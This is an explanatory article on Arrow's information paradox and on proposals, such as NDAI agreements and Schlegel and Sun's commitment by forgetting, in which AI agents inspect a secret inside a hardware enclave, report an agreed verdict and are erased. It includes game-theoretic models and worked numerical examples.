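# AI inspectors that see a secret, report a verdict and are erased: an answer to Arrow's information paradox

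## Arrow's paradox and how an inspector that is erased would work

Arrow's information paradox is that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth to him until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay. The American economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem in 1962, and it is also called the disclosure paradox or the buyer's inspection paradox. It arises whenever someone has to reveal a secret to sell it, such as an inventor looking for an investor, a software firm with an unpublished method, or a laboratory with a trained AI model. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed a technical answer in which an AI agent examines the secret inside a sealed computing environment and reports only a result whose form both sides agreed on beforehand. The environment then destroys everything the agent held in memory.

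The seller of a used car can let a buyer test-drive it, because a buyer who decides against it gives back the keys and keeps nothing. But suppose a forager offers to sell the location of a good mushroom patch. The buyer would reasonably want to see the patch first, but could then return next autumn without paying.

Unlike a car, information can't be returned once a buyer has seen it. *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (National Academies, 2003) quotes Thomas Jefferson's observation that one person can light his taper from another's without leaving the other in the dark. This makes ideas easy to share, but it also means that a buyer who sees the information and decides not to buy it still has it.

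### Arrow's argument

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether competitive markets lead to the right amount of effort on invention, and concluded that they lead to too little. He gave three reasons: invention is risky; the inventor can capture only part of its value; and a discovery, once made, can be used for any volume of production at no further cost, so any price above zero keeps some people from using it.

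Arrow stated the paradox in a single sentence. He wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", by which time he has acquired it for nothing. Just before this, he described a separate problem for the seller. Because copying costs little, the first buyer can become a rival seller and destroy the monopoly that made the information worth selling. A sealed inspection addresses the buyer's problem but doesn't prevent resale, because a buyer who pays still receives the information and can copy it.

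Three years earlier, Richard Nelson, who also worked at RAND, argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private firms spend too little on basic research because much of the benefit goes to others. He also argued that a competitive firm with a finding it cannot patent has reason to keep it secret. The secrecy is wasteful, since one more user of existing knowledge costs society nothing. Arrow added the problem that a buyer of information cannot judge what he is buying.

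Arrow wanted government, or some other body that does not answer to profit and loss, to finance research. He also remarked that the difficulty of owning knowledge is an advantage for spreading what is already known. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, called Arrow's paper and his own period pieces, written largely in terms of "market failure" and with too little attention to universities and other institutions outside the market. The proposals for AI inspectors start from the same diagnosis but try to make the market work, which neither economist set out to do.

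Arrow noted that the paradox disappears if the seller can keep property rights in the *use* of the information. The seller can then show it freely and charge for using it, which is roughly what a patent allows. But Arrow thought the law could only ever protect these rights in part, because using information in production tends to reveal it, employees take it to their next employer, and one item of information is hard to distinguish from another that resembles it.

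Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't inspect a piece of information before buying it may go by the average value of such information in his past experience. An invented example shows how this can prevent a worthwhile sale. A small firm has a secret compression algorithm, a method for storing files in less space, and offers it to a large firm that spends heavily on storage. Suppose the large firm has had many such offers, of which three in four were worthless to it and one in four would have saved it $4 million. It can't tell them apart from outside, so it will pay at most $1 million for any of them. The small firm's algorithm is one of the good ones, but the small firm could earn $1.5 million by building its own product around it. Economists call this its outside option, what it gets if there is no deal. The small firm therefore turns the offer down, and the two firms miss a possible joint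 gain of $2.5 million.

### Whether the paradox stops real deals

In corporate venture capital, the investor is an established company that could often build the start-up's product itself. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, analysed 1,646 start-up-stage ventures that received funding during the 1990s. They found that when an entrepreneur's invention was aimed at the industry in which the corporation sold its products, this overlap made a deal between them less likely where intellectual property protection was weak, but more likely where it was strong.

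The study is persuasive because the effect of overlap reversed between the two regimes. The corporation with the most to gain from the invention, and best placed to copy it, was the more likely partner only where the law protected the inventor. This is what we would expect from Arrow's remark about property rights. If corporations merely disliked funding future rivals, overlap should have put them off under both regimes.

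However, Dushnitsky and Shaver inferred the fear of imitation from a pattern of deals, which doesn't record what founders held back or why. Their sample also consisted of ventures that had already received funding, although *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), one of the main proposals for AI inspection, describes them as seeking it. The figures therefore cannot show how many inventors kept quiet and found no investor.

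An inspector would be most useful to people who hold methods, source code or early-stage ideas that have no patent protection. Inventors who have applied for patents may have less to fear from disclosure. NYU Stern's *New Research Debunks Popular Perception* announced a study, published in *Science* in January 2015, of inventors who could choose whether to keep their patent applications secret before the grant. Deepak Hegde, a professor at the school, concluded that the benefits of early disclosure may outweigh the drawbacks for inventors without a large company behind them, because publication shows investors and licensees that the invention exists and how good it is. This seems to count against Arrow's paradox, but these inventors had already applied for patents, and publication sets the date from which they can have provisional rights. Their situation was therefore close to the one in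 which Arrow thought the paradox would disappear.

### Enclaves, attestation, context and weights

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The machine's owner can switch it off but should not be able to read or change what is inside the enclave. Intel, AMD and ARM all make processors with some version of this. Language models mostly run on graphics processors, and Nvidia's Hopper generation also has a confidential mode. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), a game-theoretic study of agents that can commit to forget, cites measurements showing a slowdown of no more than 7 percent. It also lists several attacks that have got past such protections.

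Isolation is of little use to someone who cannot tell which program is running inside the enclave, so the hardware also provides attestation. It computes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote user can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they expected. If both checks pass, and the user trusts the manufacturer, they know that this exact program is running in a genuine enclave. They still have to read the program beforehand to judge whether it is good.

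The other two terms are the language model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set and that determine how the model responds. The context is the current session's instructions, any documents the model has received and the text it has produced so far. To produce the next word, the computer combines the context with the weights. In ordinary use it reads the weights but never changes them, so a model that has just gone through the small firm's source code has exactly the same weights as before. The secret is in the context and in working data derived from it, chiefly a cache of intermediate results that saves the computer from repeating calculations. Once the context and the cache are deleted, the next session starts as though the last had never happened.

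People have no such division. An engineer who studies the algorithm will take his memory of it to his next project. Even if he sincerely promises not to use what he saw, it may still shape his thinking. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of Pythagoras, who could not have shown someone his theorem and then made him forget it if he didn't pay. Game theorists have usually assumed perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun think this assumption is natural for people but needlessly strict for software.

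One weakness of software inspectors is that the data they handle is easy to copy. A model's operator may keep logs, a product may save notes between sessions, and a provider may later train a model on the conversation, which can leave traces of the secret in the weights. Erasing a session is easy, but an outsider ordinarily has no way to know that it happened. With the enclave and the attestation, the parties can read the program that does the deleting and check that it is the one that ran.

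### One inspection, step by step

The small firm claims that its algorithm shrinks the large firm's log files at least 15 percent further than the large firm's current tool, and restores every file exactly. An ordinary test script could measure both. It would be less reliable for detecting whether the method is already public under another name, or whether the program is rigged to score well, for example by storing copies of known test files in its own code. Answering those questions requires reading and understanding the code, which is the job of the AI agent, the inspector.

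1. The firms agree on the program and the question. The program comprises a particular model, its instructions, the tools it may use and the only form its answer may take, here "yes" or "no". Each firm reads all this and computes the fingerprint for itself.

2. An operator, perhaps a cloud company, starts the program in an enclave. Both firms ask for the attestation and compare fingerprints. If they don't match, the firms stop there, and the small firm has disclosed nothing.

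3. The small firm loads the secret. The program has generated an encryption key whose private half never leaves the enclave, and the attestation covers the public half. The small firm encrypts its source code with the public half and sends it in. The large firm does the same with a sample of its log files, which it would rather not show to the small firm either.

4. The inspector does its work. It runs the algorithm on the files, measures the results, reads the code for tricks and compares the method with published ones.

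5. The program checks that the inspector's answer has the agreed form and releases it to both firms. This one word is the verdict. The inspector's notes, which would explain the algorithm to anyone who read them, stay inside.

6. The program erases the context, the caches and the logs, destroys its keys and shuts down. Without the keys, any encrypted remnant on a disk is unreadable.

If the verdict is "yes", the large firm knows that the claim holds but still does not know how the algorithm works. It can now bargain over something worth $4 million to it, whereas before it would have offered at most $1 million. If the verdict is "no", the large firm has saved its money, and the small firm still has its secret.

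To complete the sale, though, the two firms still need a contract or a third party to hold the payment. Stephenson and colleagues propose a scheme in which the sale also happens inside the enclave. Each side sends in its own agent, and the buyer gives his agent a maximum budget. The seller's agent discloses the invention and the two agents negotiate. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either withdraws, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

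### The main variants

The compression example uses a single shared inspector, so both firms must accept its instructions and its model. If each firm has its own agent instead, neither has to rely on a neutral party, but each agent acts for one side, and the agents have to bargain as well as judge. Schlegel and Sun describe an arrangement in which several instances of a model hold different private information and check one another's reasoning for leaks.

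The verdict can range from a yes or no to a negotiated price. A yes or no reveals very little about the secret and leaves people to set the price. A negotiated price saves the firms a second round of talks, but it reveals something about what the agents saw, and an agent's mistake loses money for its principal, the party it acts for.

The difficulty of an inspection also depends on the kind of secret. Code is the easiest to inspect, because the inspector can run it. An invention may exist only as a written description, perhaps of a chemical process that no computer can carry out, and the inspector then has to judge from the description alone whether it would work. A trained model is a file of weights from which a reader can learn almost nothing, so the inspector has to question the model and observe its behavior, which may change once the test is over.

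There are four main positions on these designs. Stephenson and colleagues argue for sealed negotiation, in which the agents settle the price and the enclave carries out the exchange. Schlegel and Sun regard the ability to forget as valuable in itself, as a commitment that changes how parties bargain well beyond the sale of secrets. A third proposal is the inspect-then-forget market, in which a buyer's agent looks through many offers, buys what is useful and forgets the rest. The fourth position is that older methods already solve much of the problem. These include patents, contracts, the seller's own bargaining power, and cryptographic proofs, which can establish that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. The disagreements are about whether erasure adds anything if the enclave already keeps the secret in, and whether the hardware will stay secure when the secret is worth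 millions to whoever breaks it. It is also disputed whether the model can run on its provider's machines or must be one that the parties can download and put in the enclave themselves. The remaining questions are whether a language model can tell a good algorithm from one that only looks good, how such agents bargain, and whether one inspector can serve two parties who want different verdicts.

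## The case for sealed negotiation: NDAI agreements

Stephenson and colleagues call their scheme an NDAI agreement, a play on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). They published it in February 2025 with a game-theoretic model in which an inventor and an investor both do better by sending AI agents into an enclave than by talking directly. Two of the five authors listed Pantera Capital, an investment firm, as their affiliation; one listed Teleport and Flashbots, which develop software for enclaves; one listed Caltech; and one listed both Nous Research and the University of Chicago.

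The paper opens with the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who built a timekeeper accurate enough to find longitude at sea. Britain had offered a large reward for this in 1714. According to the paper, once Harrison had shown officials his chronometer, they had little reason to pay him. They kept changing the conditions, and he waited forty years until George III intervened. With an enclave, Harrison's agent could have shown the design to the king's agent, and a program would have either released the design and the reward together or deleted everything.

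Harrison's case illustrates the payment part of the scheme better than the inspection part. His buyer wouldn't pay, and locking the money away beforehand would have prevented that. But drawings alone couldn't have shown whether the clock would keep time for weeks on a rolling ship, so the authorities tested it on a voyage to the West Indies. The paper concedes in a footnote that the scheme needs agents who can assess the invention "with sufficient fidelity".

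### Enforcement before, during and after disclosure

An inventor who keeps his idea secret is protected but gets no investment. Patents, non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can protect him after disclosure, but he has to find out that someone is using his idea, gather evidence and sue. To be safe, he would have to monitor every possible use of it. Strict enforcement also hurts people who copied nothing. The paper's example is patent trolls, firms that make money by suing over patents.

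Stephenson and colleagues argue that an enclave enforces the agreement during disclosure, or "ex interim". No copy of the secret leaves the enclave while the agents negotiate, so if the talks fail there is no misuse to detect. The buyer's agent may still pay too much, but that mistake hurts only the buyer. They add that an investor who signs an ordinary NDA takes a similar risk by accepting legal liability in return for a disclosure that may be worth little.

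This argument is strong up to the point of sale, but contracts and patents still have to govern resale. The paper is inconsistent about how much law the enclave replaces. Its list of contributions describes enclaves as a "substitute for" legal instruments, whereas its policy section calls them "a powerful supplement to legal frameworks" and recommends that governments certify enclaves, subsidise shared ones and clarify who is liable for a leak. The more modest claim, that enclaves supplement the law, fits the scheme better.

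### Why the inventor discloses nothing

The model has one seller, who holds an invention, and one buyer, who might invest in it. The invention's value is ω (omega), a number from 0 up to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the seller knows it. He can show the buyer the whole invention or a part of it worth ω̂. If he shows nothing, he can develop the invention alone and earn α₀ω, where α₀ is a fraction above 0 and at most 1. The buyer earns nothing without a deal.

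Suppose the seller has shown the buyer a part of the secret worth ω̂. The buyer can invest at a price P or expropriate what he has seen.

- Investment leaves the seller with P + α₀(ω − ω̂) and the buyer with ω̂ − P.
- Expropriation leaves the seller with α₀(ω − ω̂) and the buyer with ω̂.

Expropriating leaves the buyer better off by exactly P, so he will do it at any positive price. The seller anticipates this. He will lose whatever he shows, so his payoff is α₀(ω − ω̂), which is largest when ω̂ is zero. He therefore shows nothing and earns α₀ω, the buyer earns nothing, and the two miss a joint gain of (1 − α₀)ω. The assumption that the seller loses everything he shows is a strong one, since a seller whose secret has leaked could often still earn something from it alongside the copier.

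Stephenson and colleagues also make the important assumption that the buyer won't invest without seeing anything. If α₀ = 0.4, no seller can earn more than 0.4 alone, so every seller would accept 0.4 from a buyer who hadn't seen the invention. The average invention is worth 0.5, so the buyer would make 0.1 on average, and every invention would be sold without an enclave. If α₀ is above one half, blind buying loses money, because the owners of the best inventions would reject any price the buyer could afford.

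The assumption is sensible in practice, because a buyer known to pay for unseen inventions would soon get offers from many people who had invented nothing.

### Bargaining inside the enclave

The mechanism has five steps.

1. The seller learns ω.
2. Each side decides whether to send an agent into the enclave. If either declines, they are back in the game above.
3. The buyer gives his agent a budget. The seller gives his own agent the invention, or a part of it worth at most Φ (phi), the most valuable secret that the enclave can safely hold.
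4. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. The buyer's agent makes an offer within its budget or exits. The seller's agent checks the offer against the split that the bargaining formula gives, and accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the enclave makes the exchange. Otherwise it deletes the session.

For the bargaining, the model uses a standard formula from the mathematician John Nash, in which the two sides pick the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Write u_S and u_B for what the seller and the buyer get from the disclosed part. Without a deal the seller would get α₀ω̂ from it and the buyer nothing, so the agents maximise

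(u_S − α₀ω̂) × u_B, where u_S + u_B = ω̂.

The deal creates a gain of (1 − α₀)ω̂. If the seller takes x of this gain, the product is x × ((1 − α₀)ω̂ − x), which is largest when x is half the gain. The seller therefore gets

α₀ω̂ + ½(1 − α₀)ω̂ = θω̂, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2,

and the price is P = θω̂. In the earlier compression example, the algorithm was worth $4 million to the large firm and $1.5 million to its inventors on their own. That makes α₀ 0.375 and θ 0.6875, and the price comes to $2.75 million.

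The enclave makes this possible by changing what each side has if the talks fail. If the seller showed the invention to the buyer without it, the buyer could walk away with all of the disclosed value ω̂ and leave the seller none of it, so a deal would produce no gain to share. With deletion, a buyer who walks away takes nothing, and the seller is back where he started. The seller also gains by being open with his agent, because each unit of value he discloses earns him θ, which is more than the α₀ he earns on each unit he holds back.

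Theorem 1 states that if the agents share their principals' aims completely and the secret is worth no more than Φ, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and investment at P = θω, and both sides strictly prefer it to the outcome without an enclave. The theorem needs two small corrections. First, when α₀ is exactly 1, which the model allows, the price equals the full value and the buyer gains nothing. Second, mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, because neither side can use the enclave alone. This equilibrium is fragile, since neither side would lose by agreeing, but it resembles the inertia and mistrust that Stephenson and colleagues list among the likely obstacles to adoption.

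### A worked example

Suppose an invention is worth ω = 0.8 and its inventor could realise a fraction α₀ = 0.5 of that value alone, so that θ = 0.75.

| | Value disclosed | Price | Seller's total | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 0 | none | 0.4 | 0 |
| Enclave can secure all of it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Enclave can secure only 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.125 |

With full security the deal adds 0.4, and each side gets half of that. If the enclave can secure only 0.5, the seller discloses a part worth 0.5 and sells it for 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. He keeps the remainder, worth 0.3, from which he can earn 0.15 alone, ending with 0.525. Together the two have 0.65, less than the 0.8 they would have with full security but well above the 0.4 they would have without an enclave.

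### What the theorem takes for granted

In the model, the seller discloses everything because a secret worth up to Φ cannot be expropriated. Below this value, a break-in would cost the people running the hardware more than they could expect to gain. If real enclaves leak anyway, the seller can no longer safely fall back on keeping the secret when bargaining fails, and the argument for full disclosure fails too. Schlegel and Sun, who develop the idea further, still describe NDAI agreements as facing problems of compliance and leakage.

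The price depends on a different assumption, that disclosure reveals the value exactly. In the model, ω̂ is both the part of the invention that the seller shows and what that part is worth, so an agent that sees the invention knows its value. The model also rules out exaggeration, on the grounds, given in a footnote, that nobody can reveal more value than he possesses. Real sellers often exaggerate, and an AI agent reading a polished account of a useless process may well believe it. The value is also the same for both agents, so the buyer has no private use for the invention that his agent might conceal.

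The model's most problematic assumption seems to be that the buyer's agent can easily value the information once the enclave lets the agent see it.

Loyal agents matter once the bargaining starts, because each principal has handed over the decision to accept or exit. The paper shows that the scheme can still work despite a fair amount of random error if the buyer caps his agent's budget. But a buyer can also use the cap to lower the price. With α₀ = 0.5, no seller can earn more than 0.5 alone. Suppose the buyer gives his agent a budget of 0.5, and sellers' agents accept any price above what the seller could earn alone. The inventor in the example then gets 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the buyer's average payoff over all possible inventions rises from 0.125 to about 0.167.

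The main text avoids this problem by setting the budget equal to the invention's value, or to Φ if that is lower, but the buyer has to choose the budget before he knows the value. In an appendix, Stephenson and colleagues admit that a tight budget might benefit some buyers. They reply that sellers could respond by withholding part of the invention, or that the two sides could inspect the budget beforehand. Either might work, but the even split then depends on rules about budgets that are not in Theorem 1.

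Divisibility matters only when the secret is too valuable for the enclave, as in the last row of the table. A collection of data or a list of software flaws can be sold in parts, but half a compression program is useless. If the invention in the example is all or nothing, the seller again gets 0.4 and the buyer 0. In the model, the undisclosed part of a divisible secret keeps its full stand-alone value after the buyer owns the rest. That is doubtful if the part he bought helps him guess what is missing.

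### Prototypes and follow-up work

Several developers have since built or started building versions of the scheme, though none of those described here reports selling a real secret. *awesome ndai*, a reading list for a March 2026 hackathon called Shape Rotator, collects tutorials, tools and related papers. Most of the tools are for running programs in enclaves, and few relate to bargaining.

*NDAI x Wikigen.me = DNAI* (Wiki Leks, 2026), from the same hackathon, describes an "attested diligence room" for selling things like code audits, bug reports and research memos. The seller uploads the item and sets a reserve price, and the buyer pays money into escrow and caps his agent's budget. The agent reads the item and may release only a score band, a yes or no, or an offer under the cap. The reserve price takes the place of a seller's agent. This is simpler than the original NDAI paper's arrangement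 and leaves less to go wrong, but it doesn't produce the split that Theorem 1 predicts.

The design reinterprets Φ as a limit on how much the buyer's agent may ask or disclose, which guards against leaks through the answers. In the paper, Φ concerns what a thief could gain by breaking the hardware. The plan was also to call OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from inside the enclave, which would send the item out to the provider. The project is mostly papers, borrowed code and a 72-hour schedule, so it is better read as a design than as a product.

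*DealProof* is further along. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, both running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, negotiate over a dataset inside an Intel enclave, and the hardware signs a record of the price and terms. An escrow contract on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain can hold the payment. In one sample run, the buyer has a budget of $1,000, the seller has a minimum of $600, and the agents settle on $730 after three rounds. An even split would have been $800, but one run is weak evidence of how such agents bargain.

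*DealProof* leaves out the disclosure. In its standard request, the seller submits a written description of the dataset and a set of fingerprints of its parts, but not the data. The enclave checks that the fingerprints are consistent with one another, which helps to show later that the seller delivered the files he promised. The check can't show whether the files are any good, so the buyer's agent is in much the same position as Arrow's buyer.

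The system also stores agreed outcomes so that the agents can learn pricing patterns and their counterparties' habits, and it returns a transcript of the negotiation that includes each agent's reasoning. Keeping these records may be useful in a data market, but it is close to the opposite of an NDAI agreement. The sample deal grants access for 365 days, a limit that only a contract could enforce.

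The valuation problem may be avoidable for data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that an enclave could train a model on a dataset and confirm that the model improves, without showing the data to anyone outside. *WaveCommitments* (2026) applies this idea to a speech data market. Buyers load parts of their models into the enclave, which fine-tunes them on different subsets of the data and measures each version's performance. It then prices each item by its Shapley value, the average improvement from adding that item across random orderings of all the items.

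Here a measurement gives the data's value, so nobody has to rely on an agent's opinion of it. This value is close to the exact ω that Theorem 1 needs. But the method works because the buyer already has a model on which to test the data, and a chemical process that exists only on paper can't be tested this way.

Bottazzi and Park set out to measure how much economic good NDAI agreements would do in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026). They had funding from ARIA, a British research funder, and discussed the work with Miller and Sun, two of the NDAI paper's co-authors. They began with an app that compares two people's private profiles and reveals the relevant details only if the pair are a good match, but dropped it as a benchmark because the profiles varied too much to score consistently.

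They then turned to Diplomacy, a board game without dice in which players win largely by negotiating alliances. The secrets were the players' intentions and planned moves. When failed talks left no trace, the language models formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly than in the ordinary game. Bottazzi and Park had expected the models to form more alliances.

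The result is some evidence against Theorem 1, in which agents disclose more once disclosure is safe, though the paper gives no figures for this trial and a game of shifting alliances differs considerably from a sale between two parties. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models could not tell that they were in a protected setting. They then tested how ten models respond to evidence of security, in simulated conditions without a real enclave, and found that proof of a secure enclave made some models disclose more and others less.

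## The case for forgetting and conditional disclosure as commitments

An NDAI agreement works because deletion changes what the buyer has if the talks fail. Schlegel and Sun argue that forgetting has this effect in many situations unrelated to inventions. They presented the idea at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, in November 2024, three months before the NDAI paper appeared, and published the full version in October 2025.

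They treat forgetting as a commitment device, a way for a person to limit his future choices so that others can rely on what he will do. Contracts with penalties and money in escrow are familiar examples. An agent that can destroy part of its memory, and show that it has done so, can also make commitments by forgetting.

### What it means to forget in a game

Game theorists use a tree to represent a game that unfolds over time, with each path showing a possible sequence of moves. A player often doesn't know where in the tree he is. In poker, for example, he can't tell whether his opponent holds two aces or nothing. The situations that a player can't tell apart when he has to act form an information set, and he has to make the same choice in all of them. Perfect recall is the assumption that two situations can be in the same information set only if the player has seen and done the same things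 on the way to both.

Schlegel and Sun drop this assumption by imagining a pill called X. A player who has X may take it once, before one of his moves. It merges information sets, so he can no longer distinguish some situations that he could tell apart before. He chooses what to forget, which can include things he hasn't seen yet. The pill gives him no new information and doesn't change anyone's payoffs, and what he forgets doesn't come back. He remembers taking it, and the other players see him take it.

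It is important that the others see him forget. If he forgot in secret, they would still treat him as someone who remembered, and he would have less information to act on.

### Paying first and forgetting afterwards

In Schlegel and Sun's version of Arrow's paradox, a man in the Soviet Union wants to sell the KGB a list of American agents. The KGB won't pay before checking the list, and once it has checked, it has no reason to pay. Neither side can go to court. With X, they could proceed as follows.

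1. The KGB pays the price through an intermediary and takes the seller into custody.
2. The seller hands over the list, and the KGB checks it.
3. If the KGB wants the list, it keeps it, and the seller leaves with the money.
4. If it doesn't, its officers take the pill. The seller then has the money returned, and they release him.

The earlier compression example shows why the buyer would choose honestly. Suppose the large firm has put $2.75 million in escrow for an algorithm that turns out to be worth either $4 million to it or nothing. Its gains, in millions of dollars, are:

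| | Keeps the algorithm and pays | Takes a refund and forgets | Takes a refund and remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is worth 4 | 1.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Algorithm is worthless | −2.75 | 0 | 0 |

If the large firm could take a refund and still remember the algorithm, it would always do so, and the small firm would never show it anything. If a refund requires forgetting, the large firm does best by paying for a good algorithm and rejecting a worthless one.

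In this scheme the two sides fix the price before the inspection, whereas the agents in an NDAI agreement bargain after it. The two sides therefore don't have to rely on an agent to negotiate, but a fixed price can prevent sales that would benefit both. If the algorithm were worth $2 million to the large firm, the firm would reject it at $2.75 million, even though the inventor could earn only $1.5 million without a deal.

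A buyer who remembers taking the pill also knows that he once decided the information wasn't worth its price. This knowledge does no harm in Schlegel and Sun's game tree. In some states of the world there, the information wouldn't change what the buyer does but a third party would still pay for it, so the seller can still sell it elsewhere if the buyer forgets it. But a drug company that inspects a rival's research and forgets the details may still benefit from knowing that it found nothing worth buying, and it would have learned this for free.

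The KGB can also require the seller to take X, so that he can't sell the list again. This protects a buyer who needs exclusive information, but it doesn't solve the resale problem Arrow described, in which the buyer becomes a competing seller. A software firm would find this hard to arrange, because it would have to destroy every copy of its code and its engineers would still remember how the code worked.

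### A seller who earns more by forgetting

The paper's clearest numerical example is about a pharmacist who sees the same customer on two consecutive days. Schlegel and Sun credit this version to Wei Dai. The customer wants at most one dose a day and can't store any. A dose is worth the same amount, v, to him on both days, and the pharmacist knows only that v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her supply is large enough that we can ignore her costs.

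If the pharmacist remembers the first day, she infers from a purchase that v is high and raises the price. The customer expects this and is reluctant to buy on the first day. Suppose he buys only if v is at least c, where c is one half or more. On the second day, the pharmacist's best price is c if he bought and c/2 if he didn't.

A customer with a value of exactly c gains c − p by buying on the first day at price p, and nothing on the second day. If he waits, he gains c − c/2 = c/2. He is indifferent between the two when p = c/2, so the pharmacist's expected revenue is

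(1 − c)(c/2 + c) + (c/2)(c/2) = 1.5c − 1.25c².

This is largest at c = 0.6, so she charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day she charges 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't.

| Customer's value | Probability | Pays if she remembers | Pays if she forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
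| Below 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A pharmacist who remembers earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. (The paper prints this sum with the weights 0.4 and 0.3 swapped, which would give 0.39, but the total it states is correct.) If she takes the pill, she recognizes no customers and charges 0.5 each day. Half of all customers buy on both days, so she earns 0.5.

Forgetting takes the place of a promise here. The pharmacist would also earn 0.5 if she could commit to charging 0.5 on both days. If nothing bound her, she would be tempted to cut the price to 0.25 for a customer who hadn't bought on the first day, and some customers who expected this would wait.

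Schlegel and Sun count this among the games in which forgetting allows "more efficient equilibria", but by their own numbers it lowers the average combined gain of pharmacist and customer from 0.775 to 0.75, because some customers who would have bought one dose now buy none. No customer is better off when the pharmacist forgets, and most are worse off. A customer with v = 0.8, for example, gains 0.7 over the two days if the pharmacist remembers and 0.6 if she forgets. Forgetting helps the pharmacist as any commitment to a high price would.

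The result also depends on how little she learns from a purchase. Laussel, Long and Resende (2020) likewise found that, in their model, coarse information about repeat customers can lower a monopolist's profit. But according to *Dynamic Monopoly and Consumers Profiling Accuracy*, a working paper, customer data raises a monopolist's profit once it is precise enough. An online shop that could estimate each customer's v closely would probably do better to remember.

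### Forgetting and reputation

Forgetting can also protect a player from someone trying to wear him down. In Schlegel and Sun's bazaar example, a carpet is worth $12,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the vendor. The vendor asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each suspects that the other may be too stubborn ever to compromise, so each pretends to be stubborn and waits, and both lose from the delay.

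If the buyer takes X, he keeps forgetting how long he has been there, so he goes on offering $4,000 however long the vendor holds out. The vendor sees this and gives in. This works as long as only the buyer has the pill. The paper doesn't discuss the risk that the vendor really is stubborn, in which case the forgetful buyer never gets the carpet, although he would have gained $2,000 by paying the full price.

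Forgetting doesn't always help a player who does it alone. Suppose a mafia extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, to frighten future victims who read about the murders in the newspaper. An owner who takes the pill alone gains nothing, because the mafia would still kill him as a warning to the next one. If all the owners take it together, and the mafia sees them do it, a killing no longer frightens anyone. The owners then make low offers and the mafia accepts them.

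An established firm could also use forgetting to keep out a competitor. Suppose that entering its market is costly, and worthwhile only for a rival that captures the main part of it. When the firm sees a rival pay to enter, it can infer that the rival is aiming for the main part, and it retreats to a niche. If the firm can forget that the rival has just arrived, and most of its rivals have been there all along, it no longer draws this inference. The rival then expects the firm to fight for the main part, so it stays out.

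### Disclosing only to those who commit

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe agents that reveal their private information only if the other agent has made suitable commitments, which may include revealing its own. Unlike inspectors that are erased, these agents don't forget what they learn.

The idea builds on program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz let the players submit programs that could read each other's source code. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other program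 would then defect. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining with the underlying idea that people can gain by committing to a conditional choice.

Tennenholtz's players had no secrets from each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton added private information, and illustrated the difficulty it creates with two countries close to war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 refuses it, they fight. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 2 also has a weak point that Country 1 would attack if it knew where to find it. Inspectors assessing the army would also discover the weak point.

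Suppose, for example, that a strong Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.2. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.5 to a strong Country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that Country 2's army is strong. If Country 1 offers 0.5, Country 2 will accept in either case, and Country 1 keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.1, only a weak Country 2 will accept. Country 1 then keeps 0.9 if Country 2 is weak and gets 0.3 from war if it is strong, for an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Country 1 therefore offers 0.1, and if the army is strong, the two sides fight a war that both would rather have avoided.

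Suppose also that an attack on the weak point would gain Country 1 another 0.1 and cost Country 2 0.2. When the army is strong, the outcomes are:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, and war | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Inspection without conditions | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Inspection in return for commitments | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Without conditions, Country 1 sees that Country 2's army is strong, offers a share of 0.5 and then attacks the weak point. Country 2 would rather fight than allow this. With conditional disclosure, Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself to offer a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning and to leave the weak point alone.

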